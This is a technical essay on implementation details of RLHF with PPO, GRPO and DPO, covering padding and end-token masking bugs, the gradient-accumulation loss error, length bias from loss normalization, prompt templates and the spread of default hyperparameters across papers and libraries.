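*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) lists more than 20 of these decisions, recorded while rebuilding a system OpenAI made in 2020. That system used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts, two years before InstructGPT. Before this paper, nobody had openly reproduced how those models improved with size.

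### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization system

The team chose summaries partly because they are short, which speeds up training, and partly because their faults are easy to name. A bad summary is usually inaccurate, leaves out something important or makes things up.

Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran the whole pipeline with four random seeds at each size. They trained the SFT models on 116,722 human-written summaries and the reward models on 92,858 preference pairs, then ran PPO until the policy had generated a million summaries. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate for each stage, but Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ throughout so that others could repeat the work without a search. GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, in random order.

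The win rate rose with model size. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. PPO's summaries tended to be longer than the SFT models', and longer summaries won more often, so length explains part of the gain, but PPO still beat SFT at equal length.

Two of the 1B runs failed. They drifted far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and earned higher values of the RLHF objective than the other 1B runs. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of the two policies was leaving out the spaces between words.

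The failed runs may have come from weak reward models rather than a coding error. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, against 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. A policy that closely followed a 1B reward model was therefore likely to do badly when GPT-3.5 was the judge. Because Huang and colleagues published the failed runs along with the good ones, later users can recognize the pattern.

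Huang and colleagues listed 25 implementation details, of which ten concern the reward model, six the dataset, and only six PPO training. They had to guess at some of the details even though they could examine OpenAI's code and a released model. For example, OpenAI trained for a million episodes on a dataset of 116,722 prompts, so they inferred that it had shuffled and reused the prompts about eight and a half times.

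### How a model can fail to learn to stop

GPUs process several answers at once, as rows of equal length, so a library fills the shorter rows with padding. It leaves the padding out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. Code built on Hugging Face's Transformers usually does this by giving those positions the label −100, which the loss function skips.

Some base models have no padding token. A participant in the forum thread *Module2 Graded Lab1 padding and eos tokens* described a tutorial for Mistral 7B that padded with the end token, which marks the end of a text. Huang and colleagues say this is common but advise against it. The table shows a three-word summary padded to six positions. The token numbers are invented, with 0 as the end token and 1 as a separate padding token.

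| | We | broke | up | End | Padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate padding token: input | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate padding token: label | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Padding reuses the end token: input | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding reuses the end token: label | 10 | 11 | 12 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

In the last row, the code has replaced the label of every 0 with −100, which removes the real end token along with the padding. The model still trains on the three words, and its loss on them falls as expected. But the loss no longer covers the end token, so the model doesn't learn that the summary should end after "up", and the probability of stopping there stays close to the base model's. Huang and colleagues found that models trained this way often kept writing. Their untrained 1B model behaved similarly on one post, repeating variations of "You're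 in a relationship" until it reached the length limit.

A separate padding token solves the problem. So does masking by position, where the code records each answer's length and masks only the tokens after the answer. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* (2025), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, gives a two-line example of the unsafe masking code, which is easy to write and looks correct.

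Endless answers can also come from mismatched end tokens. A chat template often closes each message with its own end-of-turn token. If the tokenizer's settings name a different end token, the model may write the right token while the software stops only at the other one. Clay (2024) fine-tuned a version of Mistral with TRL's SFTTrainer and found that the model never produced the end-of-turn token in any test. This suggests a training problem, because with mismatched settings the token would normally still appear in the output. Masking is a plausible cause, but the symptom alone isn't enough to confirm it.

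### Reading the reward in the right place

The objective uses one reward per answer, but a reward model outputs a number at every token. Huang and colleagues train the model on its output at the end-of-sequence token and use only that output as the reward. The outputs at other tokens have no agreed meaning, and in their models these were almost always negative.

The study's code finds where to read the score by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one place. This is another reason to keep the padding token separate from the end token. If they are the same, the first match is the end token itself, and stepping back gives the last word or punctuation mark. In one example from the study, the score was 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Reading one place too early would still return a plausible number, and PPO would train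 on it.

An answer that hits the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score. OpenAI's code apparently gave such answers a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling. This works only because OpenAI first shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Without the shift, ordinary answers might average −4, and an unfinished answer's −1 would be above average.

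In TRL's July 2026 documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of an unfinished answer. OpenAI's method instead discards the meaningless score. Both methods are called the "EOS trick" (EOS stands for end of sequence).

Some numerical differences don't matter. PPO needs prompts padded on the left during generation, while reward-model training pads on the right. For the 6.9B reward model, the change in padding shifted the average score by about 0.0005, which Huang and colleagues judged negligible.

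DPO's loss is correctly derived and has the same form as a reward model's, but the two methods can still train differently. When Huang and colleagues trained both on the same pairs in the same order, with matching settings, DPO's implied reward ranked the validation pairs less accurately than the reward model did at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One suspected reason is that the reward model only has to change its score at the end token, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express the same preference.

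### Dropout, truncation and scale

Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each training pass so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one part. In PPO, this distorts the probability ratio $\rho_t$. Before the first update, both probabilities in the ratio come from the same weights, so it should be exactly 1. With dropout on, the two passes use different random parts of the network. If the old pass gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the new pass gives it 0.40, the ratio is 0.8, at the edge of the clipping range, although the policy has not changed. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled dropout in PPO, and in SFT and reward-model training for consistency. On large clusters, separate engines for generation and training can also compute different probabilities for the same token, even without dropout.

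Truncating a prompt can remove the part that specifies the task. The summarization prompts contain a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:", which cues the model to write a summary. One prompt in the study is 519 tokens long, and the limit is 512. Keeping only the first 512 tokens would cut off the cue. OpenAI's code instead removes the last paragraph of the post, which leaves 449 tokens, including the cue. Huang and colleagues copied this method. They don't measure the effect of simple truncation, but the model would then train on some prompts that don't ask for a summary.

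A space at the end of a prompt can matter too. Tokenizers often join a space to the word after it, so a prompt ending in "TL;DR: " produces different tokens from one ending in "TL;DR:". Huang and colleagues leave the space out of the prompt and put it at the start of each answer.

The last layer of a new reward model, which outputs the score, needs starting values. OpenAI's code draws them from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the model's internal vector for each token. OpenAI's paper gives $1/(d+1)$, which Huang and colleagues call a typo. The difference may only be notation, since some writers describe a normal distribution by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. But a programmer who read the paper's figure as a standard deviation would start with weights about 64 times too small in a model with $d = 4096$.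 All answers would then begin with nearly the same score, which might only slow the start of training. A standard deviation of 1 would be worse, because the initial scores would be random and tens of points apart, giving very large losses on about half the pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues did not test either case.

PPO implementations also normalize advantages across a batch, much as GRPO does within a group, so that update size doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The equation doesn't specify which tokens belong in the average. Suppose three real tokens have advantages of 1, 2 and 3, which normalize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the code also counts three padding positions with a value of 0, the same tokens get 0, 0.87 and 1.73. Training should make the first token less likely, but with an advantage of 0 it no longer does. Padding can also distort the advantages before this step.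 NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* (version 0.7.0) describes a calculation that skips padding and the separators between turns, and carries its running total across the gap. Resetting the total to zero there would create false prediction errors.

Huang and colleagues did not test training without advantage normalization, but they did test an optional step that rescales the rewards. This step made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate. At equal length, the models performed about the same with or without it, so it seems to have affected the length of the summaries more than their quality.

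### The gradient-accumulation error

When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, gradient accumulation splits it into smaller pieces, computes the gradient for each piece and updates the weights once at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* uses four pieces of eight examples each, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32, but for years they didn't in most training software for language models.

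Let piece $g$ contain $n_g$ tokens that count toward the loss, with a summed loss of $S_g$, and let there be $G$ pieces. The correct loss and the one that many trainers calculated are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_g S_g}{\sum_g n_g}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} \frac{S_g}{n_g}$$

Averaging the pieces' average losses gives the correct result when every piece has the same number of tokens. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct loss is $(20 + 90)/100 = 1.1$, but averaging the two averages gives $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$, because each token in the short piece gets nine times the weight of a token in the long one. The error is worse in post-training than in pretraining because answers vary widely in length and prompt tokens usually don't count toward the loss. Libraries also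 have to choose a default for what to divide the loss by, but here the user asked for one calculation and received another.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a post by the developers of Unsloth, credits Zhaofeng with noticing the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024 by comparing training with and without gradient accumulation. The Unsloth developers reproduced the difference by splitting a batch of 16 in every possible way, from 16 pieces of one example to a single piece of 16. More pieces gave a higher loss. When the developers removed the division by token count, the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was the cause, rather than the rounding errors some people had blamed.

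The naive loss can be too high or too low, although it was too high in their experiments. They also published a proof that it is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of its length, which isn't true of real data. If the short piece in the example above had an average loss of 1 and the long piece 2, the naive loss would be 1.5 and the correct one 1.9.

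To see whether the error affected the finished model, they trained small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) with each split and measured their distance from the full-batch result. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces rose, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. The error changed the weights, but the post doesn't compare the models' answers, so it's unclear whether they got worse.

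Hugging Face's Trainer, on which many other tools depend, had the error too. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day after Unsloth's post, traces it to the default loss functions inside each model's code. These functions received one piece of the batch at a time and averaged the loss over that piece alone. The new code adds up the losses and divides by the token count for the whole batch, which the trainer supplies. Hugging Face prepared the change within 24 hours for the most popular models and asked contributors to help with the rest. It also let users supply their own loss functions, so they could fix similar faults without waiting for a release.

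People writing custom loss functions had to know whether their code or the library should do the division. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee asked whether to divide by batch size times the number of pieces, which would be a count of examples. The correct divisor for this loss is the number of tokens. The confusion was understandable, since Hugging Face's announcement had referred to "the number of samples" in one place.

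A related fault appeared later with Transformers 4.57, when some models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, carried a setting that made the trainer scale down a loss that Unsloth had already scaled. According to mmathew23, a collaborator who changed Unsloth's code to ignore the setting, the loss was scaled down twice. Each scaling step was reasonable by itself. The double scaling was probably less harmful than the original error, because it shrank every token's contribution equally and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor. But it made the training loss hard to compare with the evaluation loss, a comparison people use to check that a run is healthy.

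### Doubled start tokens

Some model families expect a special start token at the beginning of every text. Both the chat template and the tokenizer can add it, so if a programmer formats a conversation with the template and then tokenizes the result, the model may receive two. *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* shows this with Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, where the token IDs begin 5, 5 instead of 5. The program runs without an error, and the only visible sign is the repeated number at the start of a long list.

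Several users found the problem by printing the token IDs. *Special tokens inconsistency* reports it for the earlier Aya 23 8B. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr traced the duplicate to a tokenizer setting that adds special tokens, and noted that TRL's SFTTrainer turned on the same setting. The fix is to apply the template and tokenize in one function call, or to turn the setting off when tokenizing separately.

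Removing the start token from templates isn't a general solution, because other software may rely on it there. pcuenq gave this reason in *Update chat template* for including the token in one model's template. A library also can't always turn off the tokenizer setting that adds special tokens. DMaksimov, in *add_special_tokens=False results in poor generation*, got much better output after turning it on. Some tokenizers have no start token, and others have one that they don't use, so a rule that works for one model can be wrong for another.

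An implementation may also have to preserve a mistake made in training. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, the RLHFlow project explained that bugs in an early Llama 3 tokenizer had led it to train a model without the start token. The project's released template also omits the token, which matches the training. Adding the token to the template would give the model an input it had not seen in that training.

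The same visible text can produce different tokens. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares Axolotl, which tokenized a prompt piece by piece and joined the results, with a Hugging Face template, which joined the text before tokenizing it. The opening bracket of an instruction marker became token 518 in one and 29961 in the other. None of these reports measures how much such a difference affects a trained model. A single wrong token probably does little harm if it appears in both training and use, and more if it appears in only one.

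### Tests, reference runs and warnings

Library developers have several ways to catch these errors, and the easiest is an automated test. A typical padding test takes a three-token sequence and a two-token one, pads the shorter with a 0, and checks that the loss skips that position. If 0 never occurs as a real token in the test, the test passes even with code that would erase the end token from real data. Such tests catch faults that someone has thought of. The gradient-accumulation error went unnoticed because each piece's loss was exactly what the code was written to compute, and only a comparison of whole batches showed the difference.

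Hugging Face's PPO documentation includes a smoke test, a short run that checks whether the program works at all. The test uses a dummy reward model, the untrained Pythia 1B, so a successful run doesn't show that the policy is learning anything useful.

A reference run, in which developers train a real model and compare the result with a known one, is a stronger check. The study by Huang and colleagues made this possible for TRL. In version 0.9.3, Hugging Face added a second, experimental PPO trainer closer to OpenAI's implementation, according to the release notes in *pypi trl 0.9.3*. The current trainer follows the study, and its documentation includes a run with the study's 1B SFT and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time and the SFT model's 33.0% of the time.

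That result is good evidence that the PPO code can work, but it comes from one run at the smallest size. Two of Huang and colleagues' four runs at that size had collapsed, so we can learn little about reliability from one more run, good or bad. The run also tested only one task with short answers and one set of options. A user who trains another model family on long conversations with several GPUs will use many lines of code that the reference run did not.

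Metrics can reveal some errors during training. Hugging Face tells users to check that the ratio stays near 1.0 and to investigate values such as 2.0 or 0.1. This check could reveal dropout left on by accident. Hugging Face also says that the RLHF reward should keep rising if training works as intended, but in the two failed 1B runs the reward rose while the summaries became unreadable. The KL divergence was a better warning, and reading a few summaries would have confirmed the failure. TRL's PPO trainer prints sample answers during training for this purpose.

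*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar case with verifiable rewards, where the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book is one practitioner's account of failed runs on one or a few GPUs, so it can't show how common such failures are. But its chapter "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT" does show that the older mistakes persist.

Some protections now prevent mistakes instead of detecting them. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the trainer in TRL 1.12.0 applies the chat template itself when it receives conversations, so users can avoid the two-step route that doubles the start token. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* for version 1.7.0 lists a function that copies a template to another model and sets the matching end token in both the tokenizer and the model. Another utility there checks whether a template keeps earlier tokens unchanged as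 a conversation grows, which matters when code has to separate a prompt from its answer.

TRL also includes corrected copies of some models' templates. The correction for Cohere's template, described in *Chat Templates*, moves the end-of-turn token inside the section marked as the assistant's answer. Otherwise, training on assistant messages alone would leave the token out of the loss, and the model would again not learn when to stop. The corrections are specific to each model, so someone needs to check a new model family's template before training.

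Release notes are the last chance to warn people whose models a bug has already affected, but they are often too short to do so. A TRL release from about November 2025 lists "Fix bugs in CISPO conditions", according to a copy of Hugging Face's *Releases*. Someone who had trained with CISPO, a variant of the GRPO loss, the month before couldn't learn from that line which settings were wrong or whether to train the model again.

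## How do default settings change the models people train?

Anyone who starts a training run with a library accepts dozens of choices its developers made. Some are named settings, such as the learning rate. Others are written into the code of the loss function, and people who never read that code train with them without knowing it.

The best-documented case is the practice of dividing the loss by the length of the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this division in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two research projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's objective doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues suspect the practice came from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of equal length. Dividing by length there scales every block's loss by the same amount and keeps the loss in a stable range. In reinforcement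 learning, responses differ in length, so the same division gives tokens in longer responses less weight.

### Three ways to divide a loss

Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which small changes to the model's weights raise that average fastest. An answer $y$ with reward $r$ contributes

$$(r - b)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

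Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the group. The sum appears because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Every token has a weight of 1, however long the answer is. A library can safely divide all the weights by one constant, because that changes only the size of the step. If the divisor differs between answers, the library is no longer following the gradient of the average reward.

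Lambert describes three divisors in use. The table shows how each affects two wrong answers with the same negative advantage, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. It leaves out the division by the number of answers, which affects both equally.

| What the library divides by | Weight of each token in the 100-token answer | Weight of each token in the 1,000-token answer | A method that uses it |
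|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own length | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | GRPO as published |
| All answer tokens in the batch | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | DAPO, a GRPO variant |
| A constant, such as a 3,000-token limit | 1/3,000 | 1/3,000 | Dr. GRPO |

Some libraries divide each answer's loss by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens then gets a tenth of the push. The model learns to avoid short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so over many updates its wrong answers tend to grow. The effect reverses for right answers, where the tokens of short answers get a larger push upwards and the model comes to favour brevity. Liu and colleagues call this the length bias.

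Lambert gives an intuitive argument for the biased version before explaining its drawback. This version lets every answer contribute equally to the loss, and people who train a model care about whole answers, not tokens.

Dividing by the batch's token count gives every token in a batch the same weight, but that weight changes from batch to batch. If the answers in one batch are twice as long on average as those in another, each of their tokens gets half the weight. With large batches this probably matters little, because the average length doesn't vary much. It varies more across small pieces of a batch, and Lambert warns that when a library accumulates gradients over several pieces, the balance between short and long answers can flip.

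The choice of what to divide the loss by also makes loss curves hard to compare. In one of Lambert's examples, two answers of 5 and 10 tokens have total losses of 14 and 19. Dividing each loss by its answer's length and averaging gives a batch loss of 2.35. Dividing the combined loss by the combined token count gives 2.2, and dividing each loss by a constant 10 and averaging gives 1.65. Two people training on identical answers with different libraries could therefore see different losses even if both have working code.

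Lambert says the best divisor depends on the set-up, and that people who do RLHF often prefer whichever is numerically most stable or gives the loss the least variance. The example PPO loss in the September 2026 version of his textbook still divides each answer's loss by its own length, so anyone who copies it also copies the length bias.

### Two accounts of verl

In March 2025, verl was harder to classify than the other libraries. Liu and colleagues listed its PPO loss as biased. But Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained ten open base models with verl's GRPO that month for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, noted that its default GRPO already left out the division by each answer's length.

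The two statements concern different methods, so both can be correct. Or verl may have divided by the token count of the whole batch, which removes the per-answer divisor without replacing it with a constant. Either way, someone who selected GRPO in verl that spring didn't get the formula that DeepSeek had published. Two teams that report using "GRPO" may have used different losses, and a reader can tell only if the teams name the divisor or publish their code.

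These findings describe the code as of March 2025, and all three libraries have had many releases since. Changing the divisor in an existing project changes the length bias, but Liu and colleagues point out that it also changes the size of the gradients, so a limit on gradient size that suited the old loss may cut off too much or too little with the new one.

### Why GRPO favours very easy and very hard questions

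GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Right answer, without the division | Wrong answer, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
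| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

The division multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one or seven answers out of eight are right, and by 2 when four are right. Very hard and very easy questions therefore count about 1.5 times as much, relative to middling ones, as they would without it. The effect grows with group size. When one answer in 64 is right, the multiplier is about 8, four times that of an evenly split group.

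Liu and colleagues call this a bias too, because training no longer raises the average reward across questions. Normalizing over a whole batch, as PPO code usually does, avoids the problem because it scales every question equally.

It is less clear whether the extra weight does harm. A rare right answer to a hard question may be the most useful example in the batch, and a researcher might want it to count for more. But it may also be a lucky guess, since the checking program evaluates only the final answer, and GRPO would then most strongly reinforce reasoning that doesn't work.

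Implementations also differ in whether they divide by the number of answers or by one less when they calculate the standard deviation. The table uses the number of answers. Dividing by one less lowers the advantage of the single right answer from 2.65 to 2.47, and that of a right answer in the evenly split group from 1.00 to 0.94. Every advantage shrinks by the same 6%, so the relative weight of the questions stays the same.

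### What Dr. GRPO changed

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage is then the same as RLOO's, apart from a constant factor. The code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of generated tokens, instead of the answer's length.

They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open base model, on school competition problems from the MATH dataset. At first, reward and answer length rose together in both runs. Once the gains in reward slowed, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. A second comparison, on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, showed the same pattern.

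So the measured gain was in efficiency. A model that stops sooner when it is wrong takes less compute to run and to train, because generating answers takes up much of the training time. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

In a separate result, the paper's most prominent, Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Oat-Zero-7B, in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 26.7% for SimpleRL-Zero-7B. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so Oat-Zero-7B answered 13 correctly and SimpleRL-Zero-7B answered 8. The two projects differed in more than the loss. On the 500-question MATH benchmark, Oat-Zero-7B scored 80.0%, below the 83.8% of another open model, PRIME-Zero-7B. These scores show that the whole recipe worked, but they are weak evidence that the change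 to the loss helped.

### Does the division explain long answers?

The length bias attracted attention because many people had taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. The answers of R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning directly on a base model, grew longer during training, and teams that repeated the experiment saw the same growth. Liu and colleagues argued that part of this growth came from the loss, even in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Those two projects used PPO, whose formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but their code did.

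This explanation is incomplete, because reinforcement learning can evidently lengthen answers without the bias. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO that did not divide by answer length, yet answers became longer in nine of their ten models. In most of those nine, few answers reached the length limit, and the researchers judged the growth meaningful. The clear exception was Mistral 7B, whose long answers were mixed-language gibberish.

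In Liu and colleagues' own measurements of R1-Zero, right and wrong answers also lengthened by about the same factor. On 500 MATH questions, the average right answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown faster. The comparison isn't clean, because R1-Zero correctly answers many questions that the base model got wrong, so the two groups contain different questions before and after training. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer partly because hard questions need more working.

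In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a different kind of task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions by searching the web and reading pages, with another language model as judge. Dr. GRPO gave no clear gain in reward, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that it produced shorter answers with similar accuracy.

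Wan and colleagues list the division by length among GRPO's biases, but the GRPO formula in their appendix doesn't include it. If their code followed the formula, their experiment tested only the division by the standard deviation. They trained one model for at most 320 steps. They don't settle why the divisions made so little difference, but they suggest that the optimizer may play a part.

Replacing GRPO with RLOO had a larger effect and clearly raised scores. Wan and colleagues attribute this to how often the library refreshes the model that generates the answers. Their RLOO used each batch of answers for a single update, while their GRPO refreshed the generating model only every eight steps. They inferred this by elimination, after finding that the two divisions didn't explain the gap. RLOO also produced longer outputs than GRPO and read more web pages, although its loss has no length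 bias. The longer outputs may simply contain more research, since the agent has to look things up.

### Prompt templates

A base model's score can change a lot with the text that software puts around the question. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math models the same problems with DeepSeek's R1 template, with Qwen's mathematics template, and with no template, then averaged accuracy over five benchmarks.

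| Model before reinforcement learning | R1 template | Qwen template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues think Qwen's pretraining data included questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar form of prompt.

They then trained the 1.5B model from each starting point, and with a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 32 points with the R1 template and 7 points without a template, although the finished models were about equally good. Much of the larger gain came from recovering performance lost to the template. Someone who accepts a poorly matched template and reports only the improvement will make the training method look far stronger than it is.

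The right template depends on the model. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more reliably with the R1 template than without it. Zeng and colleagues found that elaborate prompts made weaker base models produce irrelevant text and destabilized training, so they gave those models a simpler prompt.

### KL coefficients and learning rates

Most other defaults are numbers, and researchers usually list theirs in an appendix. The lists vary widely for the KL coefficient $\beta$.

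*SuperHF* (2023) took nearly all the settings for its RLHF baseline from earlier work led by Edward Beeching, one of TRL's developers, which shows how recipes pass from one project to the next. The paper lists what the researchers changed. They lowered the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, cut the batch size from 128 to 16, shrank the LoRA adapters, and kept $\beta$ at 0.2, where Beeching's team had reduced it to 0.1 during training. The recipe was still recognizable after these changes.

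In *SALSA* (2024), PPO worked best with the coefficient $\beta$ at 0.2, and at 0.01 the model ended up writing gibberish. But 0.01 was best for the paper's own method, which replaces the usual reference model with a "model soup" made by averaging the weights of several models. With that method, a high coefficient pushed the length of the answers towards zero. OpenRLHF's example command also starts $\beta$ at 0.01, and a user who copied that number into *SALSA*'s PPO experiment would probably have ruined the run.

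Later papers used several training set-ups. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF with a REINFORCE-style algorithm and a value model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes training with a modified copy of TRL. The experiments in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) ran directly on PyTorch and Transformers and followed an earlier paper's set-up. For *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues ran PPO with a modified copy of verl.

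| Work | KL coefficient | Learning rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| *SuperHF*, RLHF baseline | 0.2 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| *SALSA*, PPO baseline | 0.2 at the start | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for 7B models, $1 \times 10^{-7}$ for a 2B model |
| *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* | 0.2 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | 0.05 | $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ at the start |
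| *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* | 0.05 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Glass and colleagues | 0.001 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Zeng and colleagues used even lower coefficients: 0.0001 for models up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. The coefficients in these papers differ by a factor of up to 2,000.

Much of that spread reflects differences in set-up rather than disagreement. If one reward model's scores are ten times as large as another's, $\beta$ must also be ten times as large to keep the same balance between reward and drift. Zeng and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range. Some libraries subtract the penalty from the reward and others add it to the loss, where it may be divided by a different number. No single default can suit all these cases, and a value that works in one library can be badly wrong in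 another even when the setting has the same name.

The learning rates in the table vary by a factor of 141. The highest, $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$, is oddly precise and probably came from someone else's code. One task in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* was to write about films, and its reward model came from the Hugging Face account of Leandro von Werra, the first-listed developer of TRL. TRL's own examples are therefore a likely source of the learning rate, though the paper doesn't specify which of its values came with the library.

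### Settings that hardly change

PPO's clipping range $\varepsilon$ varies far less. Hu and colleagues used 0.2 in their OpenRLHF experiments, and Zeng and colleagues and Glass and colleagues used the same value with verl. This value probably transfers well because it limits a ratio of probabilities, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

The discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less, is almost always set to 1, so it has no effect. Lambert explains that discounting makes sense when an agent collects rewards at different moments, but in RLHF a single score covers the whole answer. He expects discounting may matter again for agents that take many separate actions, such as calling tools. People who train such agents with today's libraries should therefore check this setting, which they could safely ignore before.

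Lambert finds a "large variance" in how the popular open tools implement the same algorithms. Some start the value model from the reward model, and others start it from the SFT model with a new output layer. Only some rescale rewards before training. Older PPO code adjusted the KL penalty during training to hit a target, while most newer code keeps it fixed. Lambert cites a comparison of eight such choices across five PPO codebases from research projects, and the only choice all five share is normalizing the advantages.

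Settings also differ in how many passes training makes over each batch of answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* lists four in its settings. Researchers who worked with Ai2's Tülu 2 models used one, because they found that more than one destabilized PPO.

### DPO's beta

DPO has its own $\beta$, which TRL's DPO trainer set to 0.1 by default in its 2024 and 2025 releases. As in RLHF, a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference model. The loss on a pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13 when $\beta$ times the margin between the two answers reaches 2, which requires a margin of 20 with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 200 with $\beta$ at 0.01.

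Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly over them. With the setting at 0.1, each token of the chosen answer becomes about 5% more probable, compared with about 65% more probable at 0.01. The same loss can result from a model that has barely changed or one that has changed a great deal, and a loss curve alone won't show which.

TRL's default $\beta$ is 0.1, but a value of 0.01 spread through published recipes. Hugging Face's own researchers suggested it with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and Ai2 adopted both settings for Tülu 2. Researchers who later built on Tülu 2 tested three values of each setting on two preference datasets, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.001 to 0.1, and chose the same pair. In this case, a successful recipe influenced people more than the library's default did.

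### Tuning and its limits

Careful users tune their settings, as in the Tülu 2 example. The same researchers also tried four KL coefficients for PPO between 0.01 and 0.05. They chose 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 when the reward model was larger, since a better reward model is harder to exploit and the policy can safely move further from its starting point. Users who tune this way won't end up with a bad KL coefficient just because it was the library's default.

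Tuning takes computing time, and people stop when the results are good enough. Zeng and colleagues typically used one set of settings across models from several families. They also varied the group size, the number of answers generated per question, on a 24-billion-parameter model. With 1 or 4 answers, training became unstable and could collapse. With 32, accuracy after 100 steps was about six points higher than with 8. Their main runs still used 8, because each extra answer takes time to generate. A default group size of 8 or 4 will look reasonable to most users, and few will generate four times as many answers to find out how much accuracy they would gain.

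Published tables of settings are of limited help in judging how often people keep defaults, because they list the values but rarely where they came from. *SuperHF* is unusual in naming the source of its settings and each change made to them. Of these teams, only Zeng and colleagues state that they kept a library's default, which was to compute the loss without dividing by length.

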